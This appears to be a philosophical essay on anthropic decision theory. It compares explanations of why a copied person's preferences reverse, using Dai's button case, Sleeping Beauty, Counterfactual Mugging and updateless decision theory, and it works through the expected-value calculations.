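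This report adds the next two calculations. Someone who conditions on being a decider has a credence of 0.9 in tails, so she expects $910 from "yea" and $700 from "nay". These are the earlier figures divided by 0.5, her prior chance of being a decider (T in the general formula), so "yea" is still the better choice. Someone who rescales gives heads and tails equal weight even after learning that she is a decider. She expects (0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × $1,000) = $550 from "yea", which is less than the $700 from "nay", so she says "nay" and breaks with the plan she had before the toss.

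Dai was fairly confident that rescaling was the wrong account of selfish preferences, and he expected a better one to resemble the self-indication assumption. He said he still did not know how to deal with copying or death. His objection shows that selfish people should not rescale, but it does not show which fixed weights they should have.

### Caring about branches

Philosophers of physics have had a similar debate about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The theory gives each branch a weight equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Physicists ordinarily treat this weight as the probability of an outcome, a principle known as the Born rule. But if every outcome occurs, it is hard to see how the weight could be a probability.

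Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, proposed that the weights measure how much a rational person cares about each branch. In her example, Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle, after which one successor will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves argues that Alice has nothing to be uncertain about. She should be certain that she will see "up" and certain that she will see "down", although no successor will see both. Greaves says this argument isn't specific to quantum mechanics and would apply equally to someone whose brain was about to be surgically divided.

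Alice still has to make decisions that affect her successors differently. Suppose that if she signs a form, the successor who sees "up" must eat olives, which she hates, and the one who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she does not sign, neither eats anything. Let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1, and let p be the weight of the "down" branch. Signing is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so Alice should sign if p is above 0.5. Someone who believed that only one of these outcomes would happen, and that chocolate had probability p, would make the same choice.

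In the earlier formula, there is one world, with probability 1, and the care weights play the whole role that probabilities usually play. Greaves holds that they can also play this role in learning. Alice's care for a branch sets the odds at which she will bet on its outcome. If she then sees the result and revises her confidence in a scientific theory other than by conditioning, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that will lose her money on every branch. Greaves concedes that this argument has no force against someone who insists that the result is irrelevant to the theory and keeps her old beliefs.

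After the measurement but before they look at the apparatus, Alice's successors are uncertain in the ordinary sense. Neither knows which branch she is on, just as the copies in the waiting room do not know which of them is A. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) argues that this later uncertainty explains why Alice should care about the branches unequally beforehand. Greaves thinks the order of explanation is the reverse. In her view, Alice signs because she cares more about one successor, although the successors will also be more confident of being on one branch than on the other. The two sides agree on whether Alice should sign.

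Dai's copying machine has no amplitudes to fix the weights. Greaves rejects equal care for all one's successors in the quantum case because the number of branches depends on how finely one chooses to divide them. That objection doesn't apply to the button case, where there are exactly two copies. Equal care is therefore a coherent option there, and the original has to decide for itself whether more copies should mean more concern in total.

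Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, gave "two cheers" for the caring measure. He agreed with Greaves that a person about to branch should think about all of their successors, whether or not any of them is "me". To show how little that question matters, he imagined choosing between plans that would affect several children's happiness, then learning that he would be reincarnated as one of them. If he already cared about them all, the news would give him no reason to start calculating the probability of being each child.

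Price disputed that concern for a group must take the form of a weighted sum. In his example, a shark bites off his right leg, and a clinic offers to replace it. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the good right leg from the copy and attach it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward without a leg and find that he himself signed the consent form. Price is much less happy about this than he would be about an ordinary operation with a small risk of losing a leg. He is no happier for being certain that he will be the one with two legs, or for learning that the other ward is on a branch with a very low weight.

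Price thinks reasonable people might decide such cases by principles of fairness, for example by refusing to let any successor fall below a certain level to benefit the others modestly. A weighted sum always permits a large loss to one person if enough others gain a little. Greaves accepts that someone could consistently ignore the branch weights, but she regards caring in proportion to them as part of being rational. Price answers that rationality governs how people act on their preferences, not what they prefer.

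His objection also limits the equivalence between concern and belief, because the proof depended on adding up what happens to each person. The following example, which is not in Price, drops that assumption. Suppose the original can choose between two arrangements. In the first, a coin flip decides whether both copies suffer for an hour or neither does. In the second, a coin flip decides which one of the copies suffers for an hour. Either way, each copy has a 50% chance of an hour's pain, and the expected total is one hour. A selfish original that thinks it might become either copy therefore has no reason to prefer either arrangement, and neither does an original that adds up the copies' pain. But an original that dislikes unequal treatment will choose the first arrangement, because both copies share the same fate. Uncertainty about which copy it will be can't explain that choice.

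## What each view predicts for choices after the split

Dai and Nesov both expect A to refuse the button, so the refusal doesn't show which view is right. They disagree about when a copy's preference should reverse, and about whether the same reversal should happen in people who are never copied. Under a strict version of the copying view, a copy's values have changed by the time it wakes up, whatever it learns later, while under the updating view its preference reverses only when it learns something.

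In a milder version of the copying view, closer to what Nesov wrote, the split makes each copy care only about itself, and each copy then conditions on what it learns like anyone else. This version and the updating view predict the same thing for most choices.

Each of these views needs an assumption about how the copies regard each other before it can predict a choice. These assumptions also affect the answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem and related puzzles in Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011).

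### The cases compared

The first five cases in the table are familiar and the last four are new.

| Case | Strict copying view | Updating view | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, before the labels | Copy already wants A to refuse | Copy still wants A to push | Even a selfish copy wants A to push while it may be B |
| Button, after the labels | A refuses | A refuses | A cares only about itself |
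| Counterfactual Mugging | No reversal, because there is no copying | You refuse on hearing "tails" | You consider only the actual result |
| Symmetric choice to give or keep | Copy keeps | Copy gives | Whether a selfish copy treats the other's choice as fixed |
| Room-1 ticket | Price stays the same | Price stays the same | The price drops only if the buyer rescales her care weights |
| Paying $10 so that the other copy gets $1 million | Copy refuses | Copy refuses | The copy cares only about itself |
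| Choosing vaccines for two copies | Copy doesn't mind which button it presses | Copy wants one of each vaccine | The original wanted at least one copy to be safe |
| Offer to hide the labels | Copy pays nothing | Copy pays up to 1 unit | The copy expects the other to choose as it does |
| Disagreement after sharing all evidence | A and B have different values | A and B have the same values | The values refer to "me" |

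The first row is the hardest for the strict copying view to explain. A waiting copy would want A to refuse only if it gave A's pain more than three times as much weight as B's. Selfishness gives it no reason to do that, since it may be either A or B. The split would have to make it favour A in particular, which nobody in the dispute suggested.

The symmetric choice is awkward for both views, because a selfish copy may keep even if it has learned nothing, but gives if it is confident enough that the other will choose the same way. A case from another LessWrong discussion suggests that matching choices don't always remove a reversal when nobody has seen a label. Ten selfish people go to sleep, and an experimenter wakes one at random and offers two buttons. Button 1 gives that person a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. Button 2 gives them a candy bar, and the experimenter then wakes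 the other nine in separate rooms. For those nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the first, and a shock is as unpleasant as the candy is pleasant.

Suppose the candy is worth 1, a shock is worth −1, and all ten people will choose alike. Before they fall asleep, each expects −0.1 if they all press button 1 and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 if they all press button 2, so each wants everyone to press button 1. When one of them wakes up, the values change. If everyone presses button 1, only one person ever wakes, so this person must be the first and will get the shock, worth −1. If everyone presses button 2, all ten wake at some point, so the expected value is still −0.8. A selfish person who conditions on being awake therefore presses button 2. This example involves no copies, and nobody treats anyone else's choice as fixed. As in Soares and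 Fallenstein's blackmail case, the plan affects who receives the evidence.

### Ten dollars for a million

A contributor to the same discussion gave a simpler example of a sacrifice for a copy. A machine makes two copies of you, and someone asks one of them to pay $10 so that the other gets $1 million. The contributor thought the copy should of course agree, because you would have committed to paying before the copying.

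If the copy to be asked is chosen at random, the one that hears the request learns which copy it is, just as it would from a label. The contributor did not calculate what paying is worth to different kinds of copy, but the calculation is short.

| Copy that is asked | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, updates on being asked | −$10 | Refuses |
| Selfish, does not update | 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,995 | Pays |
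| Values both copies equally | −$10 + $1,000,000 = $999,990 | Pays |

The copy in the second row knows that it is the one paying, but it chooses based on what the plan was worth before anyone asked for payment.

The copying view and the updating view predict the same choices in the first row. We could distinguish them by asking both copies to answer before either knows which of them will have to pay. A selfish copy would then agree, and would keep agreeing until it was about 99.999% sure it would be the one to pay.

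The case is a poor test of how much one copy cares about the other because so much money is at stake. A copy that has updated will still pay if it values a dollar for the other copy at more than a thousandth of a cent. Many people would give $10 for a stranger to receive $1 million. If the other copy gets only $11, paying is still worth 50 cents to the selfish copy that doesn't update, but a copy that has updated will pay only if it values the other's dollar at more than about 91 cents.

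A stranger could serve as a control. *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a LessWrong post, describes a Sleeping Beauty who is selfish towards everyone except her copies. She would rather have a chocolate bar herself than let Snow White get it, but doesn't mind whether she or "Sleeping Beauty II" gets it. Someone like her would pay $10 for her copy to receive $11, but not for Snow White to receive it, so general kindness couldn't explain her payment.

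The second and third copies in the table both pay, but they would choose differently if the original knew in advance who would have to pay. Suppose the machine leaves the original body intact and always asks the person in that body for the $10, and the original is sure it will stay in that body. If the original is selfish, it expects to lose $10 and sees the million as going to someone else, so it plans to refuse. A copy that sticks to this plan also refuses. A copy that values both copies equally still pays, because it counts the net gain of $999,990 regardless of who receives the money.

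So an agent that declines to update pays only if the original had a reason for it to pay. Another participant in the discussion asked why you should care about "semi-clones", who decide as you do but have different memories, and whom you could never have turned out to be. The contributor replied that the theory doesn't specify how much to care about each clone, but gives the best decision for any measure of care you supply. If you care equally about every clone, you make the sacrifice, but if you don't care about clones whose memories someone has altered, you don't make it for them.

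### Vaccines for two copies

Dai devised a game that can show, in some people, whether the split narrowed a copy's concern, which a waiting copy's wishes in the button case can't show. A machine copies you in your sleep, and the two of you wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. The red button gives you a red vaccine, and the blue button gives you a blue one. The third gives the red vaccine to the original and the blue one to the duplicate. You want at least one of you to be immune.

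Suppose exactly one vaccine works and you have no idea which. If both of you press red, there is a 50% chance that you will both be immune; otherwise neither of you will be. If both of you press the third button, exactly one of you will be immune. An original with Lewis's weak plural desire, "let at least one of us survive", will therefore want both copies to press the third button.

A selfish copy has a 50% chance of immunity whichever button it presses, so it has no reason to prefer the third. If the split makes copies selfish, they should stop preferring the third button as soon as they wake, before anyone tells them which is the original. If a copy is willing to pay a dollar to use the third button, it still cares about the pair after the split.

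A copy that presses the third button has to expect the other to press it too. If the other copy were certain to press red, pressing blue would guarantee that one of them was immune, while pressing the third button would give only a 75% chance of that. We also can't learn anything from the game about an original that simply adds up its copies' welfare. On average one copy is immune whichever button they both press, so that original has no preference among the buttons that copying could remove.

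### Paying to stay ignorant

Suppose both copies in the button case have a button panel, but only A's works. While they wait, an attendant offers to keep their labels hidden until both have chosen. How much would a selfish copy give up for this?

If the copies see their labels, A will refuse to push and B will suffer for three hours. A waiting copy has an even chance of being B, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 hours. If the labels stay hidden and the two copies are sure to choose alike, both will push. A then loses an hour and B loses nothing, so the expected loss is 0.5 hours. A waiting copy would therefore accept up to an hour of extra pain to keep the labels hidden. With half an hour of extra pain, for example, its expected loss would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 hour, which is still less than 1.5.

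Paying to avoid free information looks irrational, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, it is. His theorem compares choosing an act now with looking at some free evidence first and then choosing. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, you can still do what you would have done without it, and you will switch only if something else now looks better. Looking first therefore can't lower your expected utility. In symbols, if P(e) is your credence that you will see evidence e, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a after conditioning on e, then

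Σ_e P(e) × max_a EU(a | e) ≥ max_a Σ_e P(e) × EU(a | e).

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. For the $10 ticket on a six, these are $1 and $0.

The theorem assumes that you will condition on the evidence, keep the same utilities and have the same acts to choose from. It also assumes that what an act gets you in a given situation doesn't depend on whether you looked. The button case breaks this last condition, because showing the copies their labels changes what happens to B. B's own panel doesn't work, so what happens to B depends entirely on A. A pushes if the labels are hidden, and B suffers nothing, but if they are visible A refuses and B suffers for three hours.

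The other conditions hold for a selfish copy, as a private offer shows. Suppose the other copy has already chosen, and the attendant offers to show this copy its label without telling the other. This copy has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the label, because whichever copy it is, it can still do what it would have done without knowing, and the other's choice will stay the same. Its only reason to fear the label being revealed was that the other copy would find out.

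The price of 1 unit also depends on the copies' expecting to choose alike. Let r be the probability that the other copy chooses as this one does. With the labels hidden, this copy's expected losses are

pushing: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − r) × 3 = 2 − 1.5r

refusing: 0.5 × r × 3 = 1.5r.

Pushing is better only if r is above two-thirds. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will refuse even with the labels hidden, because by pushing it loses an hour if its panel works and gains nothing if the panel doesn't. If it thinks the other will reason in the same way, it expects to lose 1.5 hours either way and won't give up anything to keep the labels hidden.

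On the strict copying view, the label makes no difference to what a copy wants, so the copy has no reason to pay to avoid seeing it. The price is 1 unit on both the milder copying view and the updating view, and also for the agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* that stops caring about anyone who hasn't seen what it has seen. If both copies pay 1 unit and then A pushes, their total loss is 3, the same as if the labels had been visible. Copies that value each other equally, and continue to do so, pay nothing, because A would push even if it saw its label. We can therefore use the offer to identify lasting concern for both copies, but not to tell whether a copy that pays fears a change in its beliefs or in its concern.

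People can have the same reason to avoid information even when no one is copied. In Counterfactual Mugging, you would pay up to $4,950 to choose before seeing how the coin landed, provided Omega had predicted what you would do in that situation.

People can also have reason to give something up to stay ignorant, because ignorance leaves room for hope. Good's theorem leaves this out, since it counts what people get from their acts but not how they feel while uncertain. The LessWrong post *Treating anthropic selfish preferences as an extension of TDT* imagines someone standing in a freezing wind who will later be an upload, a mind running on a computer, in a tropical paradise. If the upload relives the cold minute once, the person in the cold can have a 50/50 hope of immediate relief.

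The post uses made-up values for a minute of each experience: 0 for cold without hope, 6 for cold with a 50/50 hope, 8 for cold with a 999 in 1,000 hope, and 10 for paradise. If the upload relives the cold once, the two minutes are worth 6 + 6 = 12, compared with 0 + 10 = 10 if it stays in paradise. If it relives the cold 999 times, the thousand minutes are worth 8,000, compared with 9,990. Reliving it once is therefore best. The post compares the upload to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whom a driver will rescue only if the traveller is going to pay once he is safely in town. The first minute in the cold is over by the time the upload gives up its minute of paradise, so the upload has to be willing to act on a plan whose benefit went to its earlier self.

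### Copies who still disagree after sharing everything

Suppose A and B meet after reading their labels and tell each other everything they know. They now agree about who has the button and what each of them would lose from either choice, but A still hopes that A will refuse, while B hopes that A will push.

A and B can share every fact about the building, but neither can adopt the other's belief about who it is. When A says "I am A", B learns that the speaker is A, not that B is A. After an hour of honest conversation, A still believes "I am A", B still believes "I am B", and both are right.

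To find out whether A and B have different values, we can ask each what it would want if it were A and what it would want if it were B. Two selfish copies will give the same answers: refuse if I am A, push if I am B. If B had come out of the machine caring about both copies equally, it would answer "push" to both questions, and its disagreement with A would come from a difference in values. We could also ask the original the same questions before the split. A selfish original would answer as A does, and one that cared about both copies would answer "push" twice. This test relies on honest answers, because the choices alone may not reveal the difference.

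In *When Beauties Disagree* (2015), the philosopher John Pittard discusses a more surprising case from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which people disagree about an ordinary fact even though they have shared their evidence. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

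Thirders answer one-third. In *The I-Less Eye*, rwallace gave this answer because two-thirds of Beauty's waking moments belong to the branch in which she wakes twice, and he thought the question could only be about the share of waking moments. Halfers answer one-half, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake, so she has learned nothing about the coin.

A forum commenter gave a simple case in which a halfer and someone else can't reach agreement, however long they talk. The experimenters also wake a man called Alex once, on a day they choose at random. There are four equally likely combinations of the coin and Alex's day. Beauty is asleep when he wakes in only one of them, heads and Tuesday. If Alex finds her awake, three combinations remain and one is heads, so his credence in heads should be one-third. But a halfer Beauty thinks that Alex was equally likely to be awake today whichever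 way the coin landed, so her credence stays at one-half when she sees him.

Pittard argues that halfers should accept a view he calls robust perspectivalism, which says that two people can rationally disagree even after sharing their evidence, because each reasons from their own position. *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a LessWrong post, defends a halfer position of this kind, holding that Beauty's first-person perspective and an outsider's are both legitimate and that paradoxes come from mixing them. It also claims that there is no such thing as the probability that today is Monday, because that would combine "today", which belongs to Beauty's perspective, with treating the two days as equals, which belongs to an outsider's.

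If that is right, a copy waiting for its label may also have no probability to assign to "I am A." The timing argument would then no longer support the updating view, but the mugging case, where the uncertainty is about a coin, still would.

Betting gives Beauty a reason to doubt the halfer answer here. Suppose Alex offers her a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she is a halfer, she thinks it is worth 50 cents and buys it. Over 100 runs, they will meet about 25 times after heads and 50 times after tails, so she will pay about $30 for her tickets and collect about $25. She could have worked this out on Sunday, and would have wanted not to buy the tickets later. Her preference has reversed, although there is only one of her and she wanted money all along. A thirder would turn the ticket down and would not disagree with Alex.

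So people can share all their evidence and still disagree, and even bet against each other, without valuing different things. The copies' disagreement over the button is less puzzling than Beauty's with Alex, because A and B have the same credences about the building, the button and the pain. Only their hopes conflict, so someone who insists that rational people must agree once they have pooled their evidence can accept that the copies disagree in this way.

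### What people say they would choose

No survey appears to bear on the dispute. Surveys of philosophers have asked whether someone would survive teletransportation or having their mind uploaded, but an answer about survival doesn't show what a person would want A to do, or when they would change their mind. Dai's remark that a copy of you would probably not push the button was a plausible guess about human nature, but nobody has observed what both explanations try to account for.

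A useful survey would put the button case to three groups. The first would imagine being about to enter the machine, the second waiting in one of the rooms, and the third having just learned that they were A. On the strict copying view, the second group should be much less willing than the first to have A push. On the updating view, the drop should come between the second group and the third. To test the milder copying view, the survey would also need something like the vaccine game, because in the button case selfish and unselfish people who are still waiting for their labels both want A to push.

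Even so, the results would be hard to interpret. A contributor to one of the threads pointed out that humans evolved without being copied, and that valuing your own expected experiences was a simple rule that worked well enough. In the waiting room, before being told that they are A, someone who follows this rule may simply picture the pain that A's button would cause them and say no, without calculating anything.

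## Remedies before and after the split

An original that expects A to refuse can act before entering the machine, but what it should do depends on why A would refuse. If the split changes a copy's values, A will no longer want what the original wanted, so before the split the original has to bind its copies or make sure that its values survive the copying. If A would refuse because of what it learns, the original has reason to adopt the policy "if I learn that I am A, push". The hard part is keeping to that policy once a copy learns that it is A.

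### How long the original can wait

Suppose the technicians offer to wire A's panel so that it pushes the button by itself. Neither Dai nor Nesov considered such an offer, but their explanations imply different deadlines for accepting it. On the strict copying view, the copies want A to refuse to push from the moment they wake up, so only the original would accept the offer. On the updating view, a selfish copy in the waiting room would also accept, because it still wants A to push. It would decline only if it had read its label and found that it was A. The milder copying view, on which the split only makes the copies selfish, implies the same deadline as the updating view.

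The original could also arrange a penalty. If A will be punished for refusing with an hour and a half of suffering, even a selfish A will prefer to push, so nobody will have to carry out the punishment. Wiring and threats work whichever explanation is right, because neither depends on A caring what the original wanted.

A resolution is easier to arrange, but it requires A to care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* distinguishes people who have lasting concerns but serve them badly through a series of choices from people who are too fragmented over time to have such concerns. It suggests that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for the second group. If the original's concern for both copies lasts, reminding A of its resolution might be enough to make it push. If that concern has gone, A will remember the resolution as something another person wanted.

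Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, describes an agent that needs no reminding. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the agent in effect asks what it would have committed itself to doing before it observed anything. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as an answer to desires that conflict over time. Someone might like $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, they will lose their preference for waiting. An updateless agent acts on its earlier preference, so in the button case it pushes the button if it started out counting both copies' pain, though the theory doesn't require it to count both.

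### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asked how one could build an agent that cares about itself more than about others. He found three possible designs:

- An agent whose utility depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise the reward arriving through its own inputs, works this way.
- An updateless agent with a fixed utility function over states of the world, which includes a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out.
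- An agent that starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about people who haven't observed what it has.

Dai thought that the perceiving agent and the agent whose concern narrows would both refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging. After hearing "tails", the perceiving agent rules out every future in which it receives $10,000, so paying only lowers the reward it expects. The other agent refuses because it no longer cares about the person who would have heard "heads". Before the toss, both would have wanted to pay on tails, so neither is reflectively consistent.

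One commenter checked this for a simplified AIXI that considers only two worlds, heads and tails, each with a probability of 0.5. After it observes "tails", the tails world has a probability of 1 and refusing earns more. Another commenter doubted that the result carries over to the full AIXI, which considers every program that could have produced its observations. Many programs are compatible with "tails", and paying might be worthwhile in some of them, so AIXI's choice would depend on how someone explained the game to it. Copying adds a further difficulty because AIXI isn't computable but every world it considers is, so none of them can contain AIXI or a copy of it.

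An agent with a fixed description of itself avoids the inconsistency because learning doesn't change what it wants. Dai didn't apply this design to the button case, but a description written before the split would fit both copies equally well. A would then count both copies' pain and push the button. People aren't born with such descriptions, so Dai suggested that they are agents of one of the other kinds, or were until they rewrote themselves.

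A commenter objected that selfishness doesn't need a description, because a goal can point to whoever holds it. In the same way, a number that gives the position of some data in a file will refer to different data on a computer with different files. This plausibly explains how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying. Once there are two computers, the pointer refers to two things, just as "I want to avoid pain" does for A and B.

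### Freezing or rewinding

An agent that foresees its concern narrowing has a reason to prevent it. Dai thought such an AI would judge the change by its current values and make those values permanent. People judge themselves by something he found more mysterious, which he called "normativity" or "philosophy". A person might decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and want to undo the changes. If they returned to the values they had before their first observation, they would care about everyone and no longer be selfish.

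The table applies these options to a narrowing agent in the button case, which Dai did not do.

| What the agent does | Whom it then cares about | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes its values before the split | Everyone with the original's memories, so both copies | Pushes |
| Freezes them in the waiting room | Both copies | Pushes |
| Freezes them after reading "A" | Only A | Refuses |
| Reads "A", then rewinds to the waiting room | Both copies | Pushes |
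| Reads "A", then rewinds to before its first observation | Everyone | Pushes, and would do the same for a stranger |

Freezing helps the original only if it happens before the label arrives. Once A has read its label, freezing would preserve the selfishness that the original wanted to prevent. Rewinding would still work then, but it would mean an hour of torture for A, so a selfish A would need a reason other than its own interests to do it.

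Dai also mentioned keeping the inconsistent decision theory, since we might value having one that isn't too alien to us. He drew no conclusion, and in 2024 he wrote that he was still in essentially the same position.

Dai was replying to Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, in the comments on DiGiovanni's post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). DiGiovanni had said that someone who becomes updateless should stick with the probabilities they have at that moment. Dai imagined a person who resolves to become updateless later, after solving the philosophical problems, but to use today's probabilities when they do. When that day comes, they could also reason that their fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution if they had known about the idea. Dai asked why they shouldn't then use the fifteen-year-old's probabilities instead. DiGiovanni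 saw no mistake to correct, since no earlier self had actually bound him to its probabilities. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have had the power to lock in their values.

This question is easier to answer in the button case than in a whole life, because the original knows what the machine will do and has a definite wish about it. An agent that wants to honour that wish therefore knows which moment to go back to.

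### A weighted sum of selfish utilities

cousin_it made a more exact proposal in his comment on Skalse's post about copied programs. He thought a very smart agent would modify itself at the start, before observing anything, and adopt a weighted sum of all its copies' selfish utilities. The weight on each copy would be the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

He gave no example, but the button case is easy to work out. Let w be the weight on A, so that the weight on B is 1 − w. The weighted utilities are

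pushing: w × (−1) + (1 − w) × 0 = −w

refusing: w × 0 + (1 − w) × (−3) = −3(1 − w).

The labels are random, so both weights are 1/2. Pushing is then worth −0.5 and refusing −1.5, so A should push. A should refuse only if w, the weight on A, is greater than 3(1 − w), which means above 3/4. More generally, if A would lose a by pushing and B would lose b if A refuses, the threshold is b ÷ (a + b).

A selfish copy in the waiting room has the same threshold for its credence that it is A. Reading the label raises that credence to 1 but does not change the weight, so an agent that has adopted the sum can be certain that it is A and still multiply its own pain by 1/2.

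The proposal guarantees only that A will do what the original wanted, which isn't always to push. Suppose the machine gives the button to the person in the original body nine times out of ten, and the original is sure it will stay in that body. Then w is 0.9, pushing is worth −0.9, and refusing is worth −0.3. The original and A both want A to refuse, so there is no reversal to remedy.

These weights fit the updating view better than they fit Nesov's. He doubted that "my future experience" refers to anyone after a split, and if it doesn't, the original has no probability of being A to use as a weight. It would have to set the weights by how much it cares about each copy. It might still choose equal weights because the copies are alike, but it would also have to decide whether the weights should add up to 1. Probabilities must add up to 1, so cousin_it's sum gives the same answers as an average,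 and an agent using it won't make an extra copy that lowers the average.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2022. He thought that if your preferences were going to change at random into one of two sets, it would be worth giving something up to have them become a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead. Someone who cares about both copies before learning which one they are already has that mixture, so they would be giving something up to keep their current preferences. Christiano was less sure that agents should prevent changes in their values in general, unless doing so required very little sacrifice.

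Others doubted that real agents could carry out cousin_it's plan. They said a robot might need an external device to reprogram itself, and so have to observe things first, and it might not know that it had copies. Two human sociopaths who wanted to share an average of their utility functions couldn't do so without significantly changing their brains. cousin_it replied that he had mostly been thinking of idealised updateless agents, not humans. A human original could agree with every step of the calculation and still refuse as A, so having the technicians wire the panel would be safer.

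### Pushing as one side of a trade

A could also push without caring about B, as its side of the trade between copies that a commenter suggested to Dai. The natural place to agree on this is the waiting room, before the copies are labelled, because afterwards B gets all the benefit and A takes all the loss. If both copies promise that whichever of them is A will push, each reduces its expected loss from 1.5 hours to 0.5, so neither has to be generous to agree.

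Christiano had described keeping your values fixed as a way to carry out trades that benefit all your possible future selves. One of his readers thought such trades were a small part of the benefit, and that much more of it came from one-way transfers, in which some future selves are well placed to help and give something up for others who are well placed to benefit. A and B fit this description once they know their labels. Christiano and the reader could both be right about the button case, since the same act is part of a trade when the copies agree to it and a one-way transfer when A has to perform it.

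Repeating the procedure would give a selfish A an ordinary reason to keep its promise. Suppose the two copies go through ten rounds, with new random labels each time. Each expects to lose 5 hours in total if A always pushes and 15 if A always refuses. If one copy refuses in the third round, the other may refuse in the fourth. Dai's case has only one round, so B can't retaliate.

We could tell a trader from a copy that values B by letting A find out that B would have refused in its place. A trader would then owe B nothing and so refuse, but a copy that valued B would still push, because B faces three hours of torture whatever B would have done.

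Copies of one person should rarely make this discovery, because they reason alike. That makes them unusually good trading partners, an advantage strangers may not have. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) discusses the idea that you should compromise with the values of distant agents who make decisions similarly to you. He sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent's choices are plausibly much more correlated with the choices of agents who share its values than with the choices of agents who don't. If he is right, an argument for trading with one's copies could be sound and still give little reason to trade with anyone else.

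### Why A might be right to refuse

Christiano imagined a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty, and on Tuesday happiness. On Monday it has reason to prevent the change, but on Tuesday it can abandon Monday's project without being irrational. He thought people are in the same position when they learn something that narrows their concern.

His main example resembles the button case. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8, and he doesn't mind whether he stubs his toe in the world with the bell or in the silent one. After hearing the bell, he would much rather the Paul in the silent world stubbed his toe. He then supposes that someone duplicates him at 7 and sends the copies to different cities, only one of which has a bell. He cares about both copies before the copying, but about only one after hearing the bell.

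Someone might answer that Christiano cared all along about what would happen to him, and just didn't know which copy he would be. Christiano found this unpersuasive because he doubted there was a fact about who "I" would be. But he thought the remaining disagreement was only semantic, over whether to say that his preferences change or that they stay fixed on "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changes.

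Christiano describes the reversal much as Nesov does, but places it at the same point as Dai, since the bell has the same role as the label. The timing matters more than the description when choosing a remedy. Christiano observed that people can avoid this kind of conflict by closing their eyes, because new information causes it, while the creature's goals will change at midnight whatever it looks at.

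He didn't conclude that A should refuse. When Dai asked whether he would modify himself to keep caring about both copies, he said you would want to if you could, though he saw no particular need to undo earlier changes. He also said the reversal applied only to things like his own pain. If he would spend any money on improving the world, he would still pay $1 for his counterpart in the other city to get $2, because either of them could spend it equally well.

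DiGiovanni defends refusing more directly. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is about evidential decision theory, which tells you to choose the act with the best expected results, given that you chose it. Critics say combining this theory with some ways of updating on self-locating evidence leads to guaranteed losses. In DiGiovanni's version of their example, with his small stake set at $1, Sleeping Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

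The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. If she is a thirder and knows that she will choose the same way at every waking, she values the later bet at

1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6 ≈ +$1.67.

She therefore takes every bet and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. DiGiovanni answers that if she can bind herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she should take the second one when she wakes, because by then she isn't choosing a combination of bets. Similarly, he thinks you should commit to paying in Counterfactual Mugging if you get the chance, but not pay if you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

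DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, bases this on the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that you at different times are different decision-makers. Your earlier self may bind your later self if it can. But merely intending your later self to do something doesn't bind it or oblige it to follow through, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. Intending to go to the gym often works, partly because exercising takes less effort once you're there, but nothing similar makes it easier to carry out an intention to endure an hour of torture.

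The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a difficulty for this view using Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller whose driver will rescue him only if he is going to pay in town. The traveller would be willing to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. You are already safe, so burning the money would achieve nothing.

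This reply doesn't fully cover the button case, because A would spare B three hours of torture by pushing the button. In the coin cases, DiGiovanni can point out that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. B does exist, so anyone defending A has to add that B is someone else. DiGiovanni does hold that a copy of him is not him. But we usually think that people have some reason to spare others from torture, especially if they would suffer only a third as much pain themselves. Even if a selfish A makes no mistake in reasoning, its refusal could still be callous.

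*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to separate these judgements. It suggests treating something like "cooperating with your past self" as a consideration from outside decision theory, while still recommending the same acts. We could then say that A would be disloyal to the original if it refused, without having to say that it had miscalculated.

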